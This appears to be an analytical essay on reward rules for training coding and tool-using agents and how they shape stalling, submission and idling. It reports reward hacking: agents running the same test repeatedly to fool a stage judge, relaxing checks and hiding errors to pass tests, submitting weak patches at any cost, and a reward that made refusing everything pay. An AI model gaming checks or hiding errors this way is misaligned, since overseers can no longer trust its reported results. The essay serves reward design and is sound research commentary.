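Cursor's team tried masking overlong attempts at small scale, saw no benefit, and left it out, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Composer also summarizes its own work during long tasks and continues from the summary. Fewer attempts then exceed the maximum length, so whether to mask them matters less for Cursor.

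Song and colleagues ran the most direct test by applying Together AI's masking rule to their own agent. The reward fell continuously until training collapsed. With their own rule, which gives half reward to working patches at the limit, the reward rose steadily and the agent took more turns. They report training curves but no test score for the agent trained with masking.

Song and colleagues suggest that masking helped one agent and ruined the other because the starting models and the data differed. Together AI's model began without fine-tuning on bug-fixing attempts and trained on relatively simple problems. Song and colleagues' model had already learned from long successful attempts by stronger models, on more varied problems.

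An unsuccessful experiment by Together AI also suggests that the starting model matters. The developers fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on attempts by Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning. None had improved after 100 iterations. The developers don't say whether masking contributed.

The two teams may also have compared masking with different alternatives. Together AI's explanation implies that, without masking, a working patch earned full reward even if the agent never submitted it. Song and colleagues compared masking with half reward. Masking may be better than full reward for unsubmitted work but worse than half reward. Testing all three rules on both starting models would settle the question, but neither team did this.

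### Forced submission at half reward

In roughly 5% of its early attempts, the agent that Song and colleagues trained had fixed the bug but was cut off before submitting. In some of these attempts, it had written tests so strict that they got in the way of submitting. The researchers addressed this by forcing submission at half reward.

Half reward can still make it worthwhile to keep working until the limit. Suppose the current patch has a chance p of being correct, and further work would raise that chance to p′ but leave no time to submit. Submitting now has an expected return of p, while running on has an expected return of 0.5p′. Running on is therefore better only when

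p′ > 2p.

Continuing gives a higher average return than submitting now only if the extra steps more than double the chance of success. If the chance rises from 30% to 70%, continuing gives an average return of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for submitting now. If it rises only to 50%, continuing gives 0.25.

An agent that keeps working may still submit in time, so the usual requirement is lower. Let r be the chance that it does. Continuing then has an expected return of p′(1 + r)/2, and it pays when

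p′/p > 2/(1 + r).

With r = 0.8, the chance of success has to rise by only about 11%, for example from 30% to just over 33%. An agent that always submits on its last turn has an r of 1 and benefits from any increase in that chance.

The visible step count makes this easier, because an agent that uses it can work almost to the limit and still get the full reward. Song and colleagues added the count because earlier research had found it useful, and they report no comparison with and without it.

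In tests with a 150-turn limit, the final agent's attempts most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, while the version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. The success rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. Success rates levelled off once the limit exceeded about 125 turns.

Forced submission gives no reward for idling, because an unchanged repository fails the tests. But it only partly solves the problem that worried Together AI. An agent that fixes a bug by accident and then acts aimlessly still earns half the reward if the patch is in place when it reaches the limit.

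The new rule included cut-off attempts in the update and also gave credit to those with working patches, so the comparison with masking doesn't show which change prevented the collapse. Song and colleagues say that giving all cut-off attempts a reward of zero had also led to a collapse. This suggests that the credit mattered, but they don't describe that run in enough detail to show that everything else was the same.

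### Submitting at any cost

Golubev and colleagues trained a coding agent that had a command for submitting its work but none for giving up. It received a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They observe that this reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost" and to act confidently even when a solution is unlikely. As in the earlier calculation, a failed patch scores no lower than no patch, and submitting one has at least some chance of success.

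They also subtract a graded penalty for long attempts, like the one in *DAPO* but counted in steps. The penalty rises from 0 at a threshold to 1 at the step limit. With a threshold of 60 steps and a limit of 80, a correct patch on the last step scores 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted early. A failed attempt that loops until the limit scores −1.

This penalty discourages looping but adds to the incentive to submit something. In a group of ten failed attempts, nine might submit a wrong patch before step 60 while one loops to the limit. Without the penalty, all ten score zero and contribute nothing to training. With it, the looping attempt gets an advantage of −3 and each wrong patch gets +0.33, so training makes the wrong patches more likely.

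In the second stage of training, the number of submissions and the average number of steps both grew. Golubev and colleagues interpret this as longer reasoning about harder problems. The agent may also have submitted weak patches more often, and this stage doubled the turn limit, so the trend alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

They argue that agents in real use have to recognize when to abstain. For future work, they suggest training the agent to report its confidence, or estimating its uncertainty from how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. A developer could then have the agent stop or make further attempts when confidence is low.

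### A fixed price for incomplete attempts

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents to use tools safely. They score finished attempts between −1 and 1 on a checklist that covers the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness. Every attempt that hits the token limit before finishing gets a fixed penalty of −0.5 because the checklist can't assess it reliably.

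The penalty for running out of tokens falls within the range of scores for finished work, so finishing can score worse than running out. Ignoring special penalties for breaking strict rules, a finished attempt that meets a quarter of its criteria by weight scores −0.5, the same as an incomplete one. If an agent is likely to meet less than that, it does better by letting the attempt run out. A finished attempt loses another 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning, and it then has to meet 55% of its criteria to match an incomplete one.

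They also tested a reward in which a separate safety model scores finished attempts +1 or −1. Incomplete attempts again get −0.5, so the break-even chance of scoring +1 is 25%. The table compares the reward for idling until the limit without producing anything useful under these rules and those of the two bug-fixing agents.

| Rule | Success | Failure | Idling to the limit | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
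| Loye and colleagues, checklist | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| Loye and colleagues, safety model | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Golubev and colleagues, early submission | 1 | 0 | −1 | Idling never pays |

The checklist row shows only the lowest and highest possible scores, but attempts can also score in between. None of the four rules includes a general reward for admitting that a task is beyond the agent's ability.

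Loye and colleagues tested a third reward that shows how the mix of tasks can favor refusal. It gives 1 for refusing a harmful request without using tools and requires tool use on the other requests. Since 2,000 of the 2,353 training requests were harmful, an agent that refused everything would average 0.85.

GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the three models they trained, broke down in all three training runs with this reward and all three with the safety model's. It scored 0% on a test of calling software functions, where most of its answers repeated text or failed to call a tool. When trained with the checklist, it scored 71.0%. The high reward for refusal may partly explain the breakdown, but the rewards differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the −0.5 rule.

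### Penalizing idle commands

A designer can also penalize idle steps as they happen. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) penalize commands that have no effect or repeat the previous command. Their agent plans its work in stages, and an attempt earns extra reward for each stage that meets its goal. A language model helps judge the stages, but the agent can fool it. For example, when a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent could run the same test several times instead.

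The idle-command rule sets the reward for a flagged step to −1, unless it is already lower. How much this costs depends on the rest of the attempt:

| Attempt and stage | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for an idle step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds, stage meets its goal | 1.5 | −1 |
| Attempt succeeds, stage misses its goal | 0.5 | −1 |
| Attempt fails, stage meets its goal | −0.8 | −1 |
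| Attempt fails, stage misses its goal | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is therefore weakest when an agent is going to fail both the current stage and the whole attempt, because an idle command then doesn't lower its score any further. The rule also applies only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, every step gets its attempt's overall score of +1 or −1, whether the step was useful or idle.

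Wang and colleagues tested this rule by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalty, keeping the other settings the same. The model solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified with the penalty and 49.4% without it. The 6.6-point gap is about twice the sampling error for a test of 500 bugs, not counting variation between training runs.

The change in behavior was clearer. Repeated commands almost disappeared in the model trained with the penalty, but rose 66.8% above the level before training in the model trained without it. The model trained without the penalty also made 18.7% more tool calls in total than the other.

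This is good evidence that a penalty can suppress idle commands when another part of the reward encourages them. It is weaker evidence about stalling, because the agent used the commands to earn credit for its stages, not to avoid a bad ending by letting time run out.

### Long attempts without avoidance

Agents can also hit limits because they try too hard to pass the tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* compares two training runs on coding tasks, one with an extra grader. The grader examined all the attempts at a task together and, among the patches that worked, shifted credit from the worse ones to the better ones. Without the grader, the number of turns and tokens grew rapidly, more attempts hit the length limit, and the success rate became hard to improve. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the success rate kept rising through step 52.

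Separate audits found that agents trained without the grader increasingly added speculative code, relaxed checks and hid errors to pass the tests. This behavior is almost the opposite of giving up, but it occurred alongside the same rise in cut-offs. The grader reduced cut-offs by rewarding concise, careful patches more than sprawling ones.

Xiaomi's team also penalizes length directly, but only in successful attempts that are long compared with other successes at the same task. The penalty applies only if enough attempts at the task succeed, which leaves the agent free to explore hard problems. Failed attempts that continue to the limit aren't penalized for their length, so this rule can shorten successful attempts without discouraging stalling.

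Cursor's length penalty covers tokens, tool calls and turns, and each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a family of formulas, one of which sets the penalty for x units of effort at

2(√(1 + x) − 1).

The penalty is 2 points in total for the first three units, another 2 for the next five, and another 2 for the next seven. This is meant to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer about hard ones. But an agent far into a hopeless attempt also loses less for each further idle step than it did at the start.
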